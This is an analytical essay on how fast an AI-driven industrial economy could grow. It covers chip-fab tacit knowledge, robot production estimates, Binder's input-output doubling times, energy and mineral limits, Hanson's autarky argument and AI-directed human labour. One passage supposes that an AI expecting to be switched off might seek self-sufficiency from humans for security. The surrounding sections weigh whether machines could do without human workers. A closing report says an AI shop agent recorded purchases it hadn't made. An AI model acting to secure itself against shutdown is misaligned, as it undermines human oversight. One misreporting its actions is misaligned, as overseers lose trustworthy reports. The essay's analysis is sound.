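### What the workers know

Even a perfect robot would need to know what to do. Lee imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Lee thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings prevent a problem on one particular machine.

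Cotra replies that AI companies will have trained their systems on these jobs before the workers leave, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra also argues that AIs may become so good at learning in general that they can read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first reply works because Cotra imagines a gradual handover. In Lee's thought experiment, everyone vanishes before they can teach their replacements, but a company automating its fab can keep its experts until the robots have learned from them. Lee questions the incentive to automate, since it might save a fab some salaries without making chips any faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from opening more fabs. Demand for AI chips already strains TSMC, and the United States has too few workers with the right training. If a shortage of expertise limits the number of fabs, copying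 that expertise into machines is worth much more than the experts' salaries.

The incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked who would train an AI for each of the thousands of components that go into chipmaking. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots. Developers trained models on a broad range of text and got essay writing, conversation and programming at about the same time, without automating each one separately. Cotra expects the same to happen with physical tasks.

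That would require a similarly broad range of physical data. The robotics industry has roughly 500,000 hours of high-quality data and needs 100 million, according to industry estimates that the analyst Poe Zhao gave Reuters. The 100 million figure is only a guess, and Physical Intelligence's nine-hour training sets suggest that new skills need much less data once a model has a good foundation. But Holson warns that each step towards more general skills still seems to take about ten times as much data. Recordings of people at work also miss faults that don't occur during filming.

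Cotra's second reply has to cover those faults. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced a robot model that improves at a task by practising it, so learning by trial is already possible for simple work. The bearing factory's robots needed about 15,000 rounds of training to grasp parts steadily. That many attempts is practical when a mistake means dropping a bearing, but it might not be when a mistake ruins a batch of wafers and nobody finds out until weeks later.

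The delay before each result matters more than the AI's speed of thought. Suppose a fab has to test 60 settings, and each result takes a month. Testing them one after another on a single machine would take five years, but 12 machines could finish in five months if the tests don't depend on each other. A population of AIs with plenty of spare equipment could therefore recover lost knowledge far sooner than Lee's "decades", while one with a single fab might not.

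Once an AI has learned a job, its developers can copy that knowledge to every other AI and keep a backup. Tacit knowledge slows the handover, but a fully automated industry would be less likely than ours to lose essential skills.

### The last share of the work

Robots may learn most jobs long before they learn all of them. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire a person for the rest and expand the whole system. Binder argues that such an economy could still grow enormously, because people who lose their jobs can move to the remaining tasks.

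Take an industry with a million workers. If machines take over 95% of the work, what remains needs only 50,000 people. The other 950,000 can do the same tasks in new factories, so there are enough workers for 20 times the output. In general, if a share *s* of the work still needs people and the workforce is fixed, the most that output can grow before labour runs short is

1 ÷ *s*

| Share of work that needs people | Maximum growth in output | Number of doublings |
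|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 1 |
| 20% | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10 |

Binder counts tasks, so if one task in 20 still needs humans, output can grow 20-fold. This holds only if every task takes the same amount of labour. If the remaining task is repair and it takes up half of everyone's working hours, output can only double. The calculation also assumes that each unit of output continues to need the same amount of human work.

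It also assumes that anyone can do the remaining jobs. If only a share *p* of the workforce can learn them, the limit falls to *p* ÷ *s*. With 1% of the work left and a tenth of the workers able to do it, output can grow tenfold instead of 100-fold. If only the people who already do those jobs have the skill, as with the two hundred lithography engineers imagined earlier, *p* equals *s* and output cannot grow. AI-directed human labour raises *p*, because the AI supplies the expertise.

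Workers also have to be where the work is. Lee's mine in Chile still needs a person on site for the last 1% of the work. If the mine used to employ 100 people for 40 hours a week, 1% of the work is one full-time job. But breakdowns happen at any hour, and keeping one person there around the clock takes 4.2 full-time workers. The industry's original 100 workers could therefore staff only about 24 mines of this size. The industry could still grow 100-fold by making each of those mines 4.2 times as large, because the person on site spends most of the time waiting. The need for someone on site is therefore a bigger obstacle to opening many small sites than to enlarging existing ones.

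Remote control reduces the need to travel. Brooks notes that people already monitor self-driving cars from a distance and occasionally step in, and a technician could similarly operate a robot in Chile from another continent. If that robot breaks down, somebody still has to be there to fix it, unless another robot can.

The workers must also be willing. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with a society in which an AI tells them what to do through an earpiece. But growth isn't very sensitive to workers refusing. If half the workforce refused, the limit with 1% of the work remaining would fall from 100-fold to 50-fold, a loss of one doubling. The limit assumes that the industry can't recruit from outside, but the AI supply chain employs a small fraction of humanity, so it could hire many more people.

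Automating the last few tasks adds little to growth at first. Going from 5% human work to 1% allows only 2.3 more doublings. Binder expects that by the time the machine economy has grown 20-fold, somebody will probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks. The incentive would be strong, because wages for those jobs would rise as workers became scarce. But these would also be the tasks that every earlier attempt had failed to automate, so they might well take longer than the ones before them.

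Machines would be independent of humans only if they could do every essential task. If people still did an essential 1% of the work, production would stop when they left, just as it would if they did half. Growth doesn't bring independence closer. Suppose the AI supply chain needs 30 million workers today. Automating 99% of the work would reduce that to 300,000, but growing 100-fold would bring it back to 30 million.

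## How fast a machine-run industry could grow

If machines could do every essential task in the AI supply chain, a shortage of workers would no longer limit its growth, because its factories could make the workers too. Premise 5 of the argument is that building such an industry takes time. That time depends on how long people need to build the first large robot workforce and how quickly that workforce can multiply.

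### The first robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They extrapolated current production, compared it with past surges in demand for other goods, and checked which factories and parts would run short.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
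|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière therefore doubted that the pace would last. It had not slowed by mid-2026. Counterpoint Research found that shipments had nearly quadrupled in a year, which is still a doubling about every six months.

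Wars show how much a sudden rise in demand can speed up production. US output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War raised demand, and 2.8-fold a year once it had. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. For robots, a similar change would mean doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established types such as robotic arms and drones, and five to eight months for four-legged robots. Robot production could grow more slowly than this, because wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, or faster, because robots that replace manual workers would be worth far more money than any of the goods in the comparison.

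Building new factories causes the first delay. A robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually more than two years in the West, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. A workforce of 40,000 could build them, and running them would take at most about 120,000 people.

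Most parts of a humanoid robot are plentiful. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, one type of precision reducer, each year. A typical humanoid needs six, so current supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else buys any. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold if manufacturers rushed to expand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands would lower that figure, because they could triple the number of reducers in each robot.

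If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. At 10 million a year, replacing 30 million workers in the AI supply chain one for one would take three years. These estimates assume that people run the factories throughout and leave out robots that help build robots. Denain and Rivière expect such help to shorten the timeline, but only after the first few waves of production.

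### When output becomes capital

The simplest way to see how fast machines could multiply is to imagine an economy that makes only one product, which it can use either as a material or as equipment. Three numbers describe it:

- *a* is the amount of the product that the economy uses up to make one more unit.
- *b* is the amount of equipment, or capital, it needs to make one unit a year.
- *d* is the share of its capital that wears out each year.

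With capital *K*, the economy makes *K* ÷ *b* units a year. Production uses up a share *a* of them, which leaves (1 − *a*) × *K* ÷ *b* for new capital. Of this, *d* × *K* only replaces what has worn out. Dividing the remainder by *K* gives the growth rate:

*g* = (1 − *a*) ÷ *b* − *d*

If, purely for illustration, *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.1, then *g* is about 0.73 a year and the doubling time, ln 2 ÷ *g*, is about 11 months. If each unit of output needed twice as much capital, the doubling time would be a little over two years.

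The formula assumes that nobody consumes anything. Forethought's researchers acknowledge, in discussing their own estimate, that people today consume about 80% of output and reinvest about 20%, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued. Wear slows growth further. In the example, reinvesting only a fifth of the surplus gives a growth rate of 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 − 0.1, or about 0.07, and a doubling time of ten years. More than half the investment goes into replacing old machines.

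Companies invest so little now partly because, as Binder points out, extra machines are useless without people to operate them. Robots would remove that limit.

### Binder's calculation

A real economy makes thousands of products, most of which go into making others. In the first part of the essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder extends the calculation to the whole US economy using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, includes electricity, ore and machining.

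The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is a good record for an economy with roughly the usual structure, but an economy devoted to copying itself would be structured very differently.

The calculation has four steps:

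1. Take the US tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, to find what each industry uses up per dollar of output.
2. Add the equipment and buildings each industry needs, and how fast they wear out.
3. Replace the workers with robots and computing, and add what these cost to every industry's requirements.
4. Find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together if they reinvest everything.

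For the third step, Binder again assumes a $30,000 robot that works almost around the clock. Every job, physical or not, also needs computing. Binder uses an estimate that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match a human brain. On that basis, one eight-chip AI server, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can replace more than a hundred workers.

The doubling time is not very sensitive to these prices. If robots cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needed ten times the computing, the doubling time at today's operating hours would rise from 15 months to 25. Growth could therefore be fast even with fairly poor robots, since a robot that works at a fifth of human speed is like one that costs five times as much. This calculation doesn't account for jobs that robots can't do at all.

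The estimate for the brain is uncertain by four orders of magnitude, so the true cost of computing could exceed even the tenfold case. But if prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the recent rate Roodman found, even a hundredfold excess would disappear in less than two years.

The fourth step comes from von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine described earlier. Suppose an economy makes only machines and electricity. Making one new machine a year takes half a machine in the workshop and half a machine in the power station, so each existing machine supports the production of one new machine a year. If half the new machines go to workshops and half to power stations, both grow at the same rate and the economy doubles about every eight months. With any other split, a shortage of one would eventually limit the growth of the other.

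If the power station needs twice as much equipment for the same electricity, it takes one and a half machines to make one new machine a year. The doubling time then rises to just over 12 months, even though the workshops are as productive as before. Binder does the same calculation with 398 industries, which shows how a slow industry affects all the others.

The resulting economy is very different from today's. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. Robots make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. The table gives doubling times in months, calculated from Binder's growth rates. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it.

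| | Today's operating hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Labour from robots and chips | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

"Wartime hours" means that plants run day and night but still stop for maintenance. Binder expects an automated economy to operate between that level and the theoretical maximum in the last column. In that range, it would double every 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything, or every 15 to 26 months with Binder's illustrative allowance for consumption.

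### Delays and reinvestment

A factory ties up steel and machinery before it produces anything. At today's interest rates, a two-year wait adds only about 10% to the cost of capital. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same materials could have more than doubled in those two years if workers had used them immediately.

Suppose capital would grow at a rate *c* if it started work immediately. With an average delay of *τ* years, today's new capital comes from the smaller economy of *τ* years ago, so the actual growth rate satisfies

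*g* = *c* × e^(−*gτ*)

If *c* is 0.8, the economy doubles in 10 months with no delay. For a plant that takes three years to build, the average delay is about a year and a half, because the last materials arrive shortly before it opens. That raises the doubling time to 20 months. Better machines would then help less, since doubling *c* would cut the doubling time from 10 months to 5 without the delay, but only from 20 months to 13 with it.

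Binder's table assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Six months is reasonable for ordinary factories that take a year to build. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and robot crews could work through the night. The figure is more doubtful for chip factories. Some readers of the series argued that advanced chips could become the main bottleneck because of their long lead times and very complex supply chain.

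Binder replied that chips account for a small part of the capital, so the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding chip production more. But the small share shows only that this expansion would take few of the economy's resources, and extra resources might not speed up production. Even building more copies of ASML's existing lithography machines requires mirrors and lasers that only a few workshops know how to make. Binder had not studied this bottleneck in detail, and the argument about takeoff depends on it more than on the growth of industry as a whole.

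The share of output the economy reinvests is a choice rather than a fact about production. Binder calculates that if the economy reinvested half, it would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services people received. Competition could push reinvestment higher. If two countries start with equal output and could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half, the other will have about twice its output after two years.

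The demand that matters for takeoff need not come from households. Readers have asked who would want all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. But an AI developer that wants a thousand times as much computing could use more power stations and chip factories long after consumers have enough cars.

### Starting from today's economy

All these figures are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how long changing that mix would take.

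In a simple model, a robot-run sector receives a share of the economy's output each year and reinvests everything it makes. If that share is 13% of GDP, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1%, total output doubles in about twelve. The difference is only about seven years because the sector doubles in size about once a year, and it takes about seven doublings to make up for a start 130 times smaller. A small group of investors could therefore delay the expansion by waiting to invest, but investing only a small amount would hardly prevent it.

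Binder's full model covers 71 industries and keeps everyone's consumption at or above today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy now makes so little of them compared with what it would need. Energy output grows slowest because energy is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of equipment. With half of output saved and an average construction delay of six months, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. With 30% saved and a delay of a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

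Saving more than about 70% barely helps, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment doesn't help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion worth, but much of this is housing and other property that people are using, and reusing the rest would shorten the process by a few months at most.

Binder checks the number of robots in the model against Epoch AI's estimates. The model has more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year, which is roughly consistent with making 5 to 15 million a year by the third. The comparison supports the early part of the build-up, but not the later growth of energy and machinery.

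This model's timeline begins when AI and robots can already do every job, so it excludes any years spent reaching that point. Early robot construction crews would also be slower than experienced ones. But companies will probably have built many of the necessary factories before the last jobs are automated, which would shorten the transition.

Computing can also grow faster than the industry that supports it, at least for a while. It has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. People achieved this in an economy that takes decades to double, because a small industry can grow by drawing resources from larger ones. A machine-run economy could do the same. If data centres went from 0.5% of output to 50%, computing could grow a hundredfold, or less than seven doublings, without total output growing, provided other industries could switch to supplying them. After that,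 computing's growth would be limited by how fast the rest of the economy grew and how fast chips became more efficient.

### Whether doublings would get shorter

The results so far assume the production methods of 2017, which made sense when workers were expensive and factories had to accommodate them. Binder has also calculated how fast a machine-run economy would grow if it chose again from current and past methods. The central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

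Part of the gain comes from leaving out what robots don't need, such as offices, canteens and payroll departments, and part comes from building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In the one-product example, suppose cheaper machines reduce *b* from 0.6 to 0.48 but double the rate of wear from 0.1 to 0.2. Growth then rises from 0.73 to 0.84 a year if the economy reinvests everything, but falls from 0.07 to 0.01 if it reinvests only a fifth. Durable machines therefore make sense today but would be a poor choice in an economy that doubles every year, where output would grow a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life.

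Old production methods could also become useful again. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one for the same output, but needed much less machinery. If robot labour were cheap, a mill built the old way might be the better investment.

Binder is most confident about the gain from removing what only human workers need, which alone gives a doubling time of about nine months. The other gains depend on rougher estimates, such as how cheaply engineers could build each kind of equipment. The four-to-eight-month range also assumes that permits take no time and that all construction matches the fastest speeds shown to be possible.

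*The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, May 2025), reaches a similar starting point. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to nearly half of their physical capital. This ratio is (1 − *a*) ÷ *b* in the formula above. If all that output had been new capital, the capital stock would have doubled in about two years. The calculation leaves out wear, which would slow the doubling, and compounding, which would speed it up, but the two effects roughly cancel. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that running factories at night and better management by AI would cut the doubling time to about a year or less.

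Their second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that did six times the work of a labourer earning $40,000 a year would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But these robots would also have to build new factories. If companies now recover the cost of a factory over ten years, an industry that doubles every year would have to recover it in one. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one or two years for this reason, then lower it to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

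The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and both calculations rely on similar US data. Davidson and Hadshar also summarize their result less precisely than "about a year". At one point they expect doublings to take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Davidson and Hadshar expect the time it takes the number of robots to double to shrink with experience. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time production doubles. They estimate that the number of robots will double one to five times before robots become twice as easy to make, which would double their growth rate. For the economy as a whole, this has taken about three doublings.

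Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. Nine doublings, or about 500-fold growth, would then take just over five years, compared with nine years if every doubling took a year. If costs halved after every five doublings instead of every three, the same growth would take seven years. Experience therefore makes a modest difference at first and a very large one later. Davidson and Hadshar think that, with the help of nanotechnology, doublings could eventually take days or weeks.

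An experience curve based on past prices could exaggerate how quickly a machine-run industry would speed up. Binder's study of old production methods found that the fastest rate at which the US economy could have copied itself, if labour had been free, has fallen by more than half since 1947. Manufacturers learned a great deal in those seventy years, but mostly about replacing workers with machinery, which lowered their total costs while increasing the capital they needed for each unit of output. Engineers who no longer had to save labour could concentrate on saving capital, but there is little historical evidence of how fast they would progress.

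A smarter engineer might also learn more from each robot built. Forethought's researchers think superintelligence could perhaps learn ten times as much per robot, so it would need only 10 billion robots to make an improvement that takes people 100 billion. On this view the gain happens once, and learning then continues at the old pace. A commenter replied that some engineers get a bridge right on the first attempt, while less knowledgeable builders need a thousand failures. If industrial design works like that, superintelligence could save far more than the three or four doublings of production that a tenfold gain represents.

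### Energy and materials

Energy would probably limit growth before any other industry. Binder compares industries by payback time, which is how long their equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and everything its suppliers use up. An industry with a payback time of *T* years can't grow faster than 1 ÷ *T* per year. With today's mix of fuels, power generation has a payback time of about a month. If solar panels replaced fossil fuels, that would rise to about 1.6 years, and the whole economy would double every 17 months instead of every 7.

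Fossil fuels are a poor alternative. By the time the economy had grown fourfold, it would have used up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder estimates that growth would be about as slow with nuclear power as with solar.

A commenter on Forethought's note argued that solar power sets a hard limit on growth. Studies find that a panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another, so the commenter concluded that a solar-powered industry would need at least a year to double. But new panels contribute energy as soon as they are installed, which reduces the minimum doubling time to 0.69 times the one-to-four-year payback time, or between 8 months and 2.8 years. Storage for nights and cloudy weather would lengthen this.

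Others replied that energy payback times reflect how people make panels now, and that some living plants double within days. Binder has sketched a solar power system designed to expand quickly, with thin panels that last one year instead of 25. In about ten days, it would generate as much energy as it took to build, including storage and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. The energy supply could then double in two or three weeks, counting the factories and the time needed to build them. The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and the estimate covers only energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could take longer because their supply chains are more complex. Even if energy were free, current methods of making steel and machine tools would keep the whole economy's doubling time above five months.

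Minerals matter less in Binder's model. As miners exhaust the best deposits, they have to dig up more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc would increase two- to threefold over the first several doublings. But mining is such a small part of the economy that this increase, and similar ones for iron and other ores, would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Copper becomes a more serious problem once the economy is about ten times its current size, though aluminium can replace it in most wiring.

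This accounts for the cost of difficult mining but not the time it takes. Another of Forethought's commenters pointed out that a new mine typically takes more than ten years of exploration and assessment, then 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction. Forethought replied that a three-year construction period doesn't require a three-year doubling time, because an industry that doubles every year can build eight times its current mining capacity in each three-year cycle. This works if somebody has already found enough ore and the industry commits equipment to mines years before it needs them. The long exploration period is harder to dismiss, although robots could survey many sites at once.

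### Possible and likely growth

In September 2026 Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, and commented that Binder's analyses "show an industrial explosion is possible, but say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because a maximum growth rate doesn't tell us how likely that growth is. Binder similarly argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and the input-output tables can't settle whether they are right. But the calculation does show that if machines do all the work, the time it takes to build factories isn't enough on its own to keep growth at a few per cent.

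Even with full automation, governments might not allow such growth. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the page that introduces the interview, describes annual doubling as possible "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". This could be true partly because the 2017 tables already describe a heavily regulated economy. They include the cost of meeting existing rules, but not rules that lawmakers might write in response to robot factories spreading across the countryside.

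Permits can also cause delays without raising costs much. If approval takes three years but companies can apply before they order any steel, the wait doesn't tie up capital. But an industry that doubles every year would have to request approval now for eight times its current size. Local authorities that already struggle to connect housing estates to the grid seem unlikely to approve that quickly.

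Binder expects competition to overcome such resistance because some place will always allow the robots. If one US state bans them, another will take the business, and if the United States gives them up, China will gain a much larger industrial base. Forethought similarly expects growth through the whole supply chain to favour China and the Gulf states, which combine strong industry with more permissive rules.

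This argument is persuasive for steel, robots and solar panels, which many countries could make, but less so for advanced chips, because every maker of them depends on ASML's lithography machines. The few governments with influence over ASML could slow the growth of computing even if they couldn't stop that of factories. A country that welcomed the robots but couldn't get the lithography machines might double its steel output every year and still have to run its AI on older chips.

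## Whether AI needs to replace humans or only to employ them

By Binder's figures, an industry run by machines could double about once a year. But AI needs such an industry only if, as premise 4 assumes, people would refuse to do the work or be too few to do it. So far, people have increased AI's computing capacity 2.6-fold a year, slightly faster than Binder expects a fully automated economy to grow.

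We can roughly estimate how long they could keep this up. Suppose the AI supply chain employs 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, and each increase in computing takes a proportional increase in staff. The world has about 3.5 billion workers. If computing grew 2.6-fold a year, the supply chain would employ a tenth of them after two and a half years and half of them after a little over four. A tenfold rise in each worker's output over that period would add 2.4 years to each estimate. Assuming proportional staffing is pessimistic, because some of the growth in computing comes from better chips, which don't take more people to make.

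Human labour could therefore support a takeoff lasting a year or two, and perhaps five. Premise 4 becomes plausible only if takeoff needs many more doublings of hardware than that, or if people stop cooperating.

### The cost of self-sufficiency

Even an AI that could manage without people might do better by trading with them. In *Dreams of Autarky*, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) argues that futurists tend to expect an unrealistic degree of autarky, or self-sufficiency. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used. Now factories assemble goods from parts made far away, and those parts are made from materials that come from other places. Specialists who work near each other improve much faster, and the gains far outweigh the cost of transport. Hanson suspects that we imagine the future as a self-sufficient tribe with better tools because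 our minds evolved in small tribes.

Hanson uses space colonies as one example. Moving material to and from orbit is so expensive that anyone who expects colonies soon must assume they will make almost everything themselves. A self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier, yet hardly anyone wants to build one.

Forethought's figures on how costs fall with experience give a rough idea of how expensive isolation would be. Across the whole economy, costs have halved after about every three doublings of production. A group of factories that makes 1% as much as the rest of the world is 6.6 doublings behind, so if it had to learn everything from its own experience, its goods would cost about 4.6 times as much. An AI would start with the designs people already have, so this penalty would apply mainly to later improvements. Its home market would also be small, with room for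 perhaps one producer of each specialised part, which leaves little scope for competition or for trying several approaches at once.

Hanson's explanation of why people believe in autarky doesn't show that they are wrong, and Hanson accepts that high levels of it are physically possible. Hanson argues that people won't choose it because the costs exceed the benefits. An AI might weigh these differently. Countries pay extra for their own chip factories because they worry about losing access to foreign ones, and an AI that expected people to switch it off might also accept slower growth for security.

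Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single program with broad common sense. This example now counts against Hanson's theory, because developers have built single models that can hold a conversation, write programs and prove theorems. But the industry that supplies the equipment these models run on has so far fit the theory. It is highly interdependent, with mirrors coming from one company and lasers from another.

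### Sudden growth in one place

Hanson also applies the argument to what the essay calls a "local singularity", in which one small group suddenly advances so fast that it outgrows everyone else. This would require a technology that improves through the group's own discoveries alone and is powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson knew of none. Chips, for instance, keep getting harder to shrink, and the industry has kept shrinking them because a richer world can spend more on the problem. Isolated regions have historically grown more slowly than connected ones.

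This is a good argument against one company outgrowing the world in chips, power stations and robots. It is weaker against the software loop, which runs on chips the company already owns. While the software keeps improving, progress depends mostly on advances inside the company, a condition Hanson thought no technology met. The company would still need power and repairs, but it could buy those at the ordinary rate.

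Growth could be fast even with interdependence. By Hanson's estimates, the world economy doubled about every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years before the industrial revolution and every fifteen years in the century or so before the essay. A third speedup as large as either of these would cut the doubling time to between one and three months. Two past speedups are very weak evidence for a third, but Hanson thinks it is not crazy to imagine one. But he disputes that the growth would happen in one place while the rest of the world stood still.

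In the forum discussion *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, one commenter accepts that AI will be part of an interdependent economy but doubts that people will. The commenter argues that an AI could speed up the work around it far more easily by copying itself than by trying to make humans work faster, and that the copies could then specialise and trade with one another.

Economists would usually answer that trade is worthwhile even when one side is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can inspect ten machines or lay two cables, while a person can inspect one machine or lay one cable. Each cable the person lays saves the robot half an hour, enough for five inspections. The robot's owner gains from hiring the person at any hourly wage below the value of those five inspections.

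But this works only while robots are scarce. If the owner can easily get another robot, half an hour of robot time is worth only what it costs. A $30,000 robot that runs around the clock for three years costs $1.14 an hour, excluding repairs and electricity. The owner would pay the person at most 57 cents an hour, which few people could live on. Trade therefore protects human jobs best at the start, when there are few robots, which is also the period that matters most for takeoff speed.

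### AI-directed human labour

AI could also make the people it employs much more productive. AI-directed human labour is the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes. Workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI follow their work and advise them. The AI could use the same data to improve how whole factories run, and could coordinate people on complicated projects by adjusting everyone's plans as the work progresses. None of this requires better robots, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come before robot factories.

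Forethought estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. This figure comes from multiplying three gains, which gives twelve, and rounding down. The forum version of Forethought's note adds that the increase could happen within a few years.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2-fold | The best workers in a firm do 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
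| Better-run organisations | 3-fold | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2-fold | People move to manual work when AI takes over desk jobs |

The first gain is the easiest to compare with evidence, though most of that evidence comes from offices. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a study in which generative AI raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. The larger gain for novices fits the idea that AI passes on what the best workers know, but the average gain is far less than a doubling. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI help improved how staff interacted with customers but not how well they resolved customers' problems. The AI help also disrupted the work of the best performers.

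These studies tested AI that offers suggestions, while Forethought envisions AI that knows more about the job than anyone doing it. Working at a support desk is also not much like working on a building site. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of AI help for scientists doing physical work, notes that research on AI assistance has mostly looked at desk work, and mentions a notable exception in AI that helps factory workers deal with production line faults.

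The threefold gain from better organisation probably overlaps with the other two. A top firm may be more productive partly because it hires better workers, a gain already included in the first row, or because it owns better machines, which it wouldn't get from advice alone. If the gain from organisation were only 1.5-fold and the gain per worker were 14%, the total would be 3.4-fold instead of twelvefold.

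More workers also need more equipment. A common rule of thumb in economics is that when labour increases and equipment doesn't, output rises roughly with the 0.6 power of labour. Doubling both the number of workers and their productivity would then raise output by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3. If better organisation tripled that, output would rise about sevenfold. With the more pessimistic figures, it would rise about 2.5-fold.

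Readers of Forethought's note disagreed about the total too. One thought there would not be enough steel for a tenfold increase if the economy made more of the same goods, but that the increase might be feasible if production shifted to more valuable goods. Another suspected that the worldwide gain could be more than tenfold, because AI could bring the methods of rich countries' firms to low-paid workers elsewhere. Weak institutions might prevent that, as they do now.

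Tenfold growth over three years would mean a doubling every 11 months, about as fast as Binder's economy without human workers. Even the 2.5-fold increase would mean a doubling every 27 months, which is extremely fast by historical standards. But the increase happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Forethought expects robots to meet further demand for physical labour after that.

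For AI hardware, the gain would vary by stage. Building data centres takes thousands of people per site, so better direction and more recruits could help a great deal. Faster workers would help less in a chip factory that already runs day and night. AI might help chipmaking more by guiding newly trained technicians through repairs that only a few experts now understand, since companies could then staff more factories. There might be plenty of time for this. In a debate with Cotra, Lee says that AI could direct a whole society of workers in this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

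### AI as an employer in 2026

AI systems have begun to hire people, on a very small scale. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by having it run businesses, started with a vending machine in Anthropic's office and moved on to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the AI running the café advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. The café later passed a Swedish labour inspection. At the San Francisco shop, an AI called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

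The AI managers are not yet good enough to triple anyone's output. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna, an Andon Labs agent with $100,000 and a three-year lease, made staff scheduling mistakes and placed large orders the shop didn't need. When about 25 journalists gave another Andon agent dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the event. At a business conference that Lichtenberg covered, Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said that the agents do best in the simplest businesses. He guesses that AI could fully replace the people in a company like Walmart in about two years and in health care in about five.

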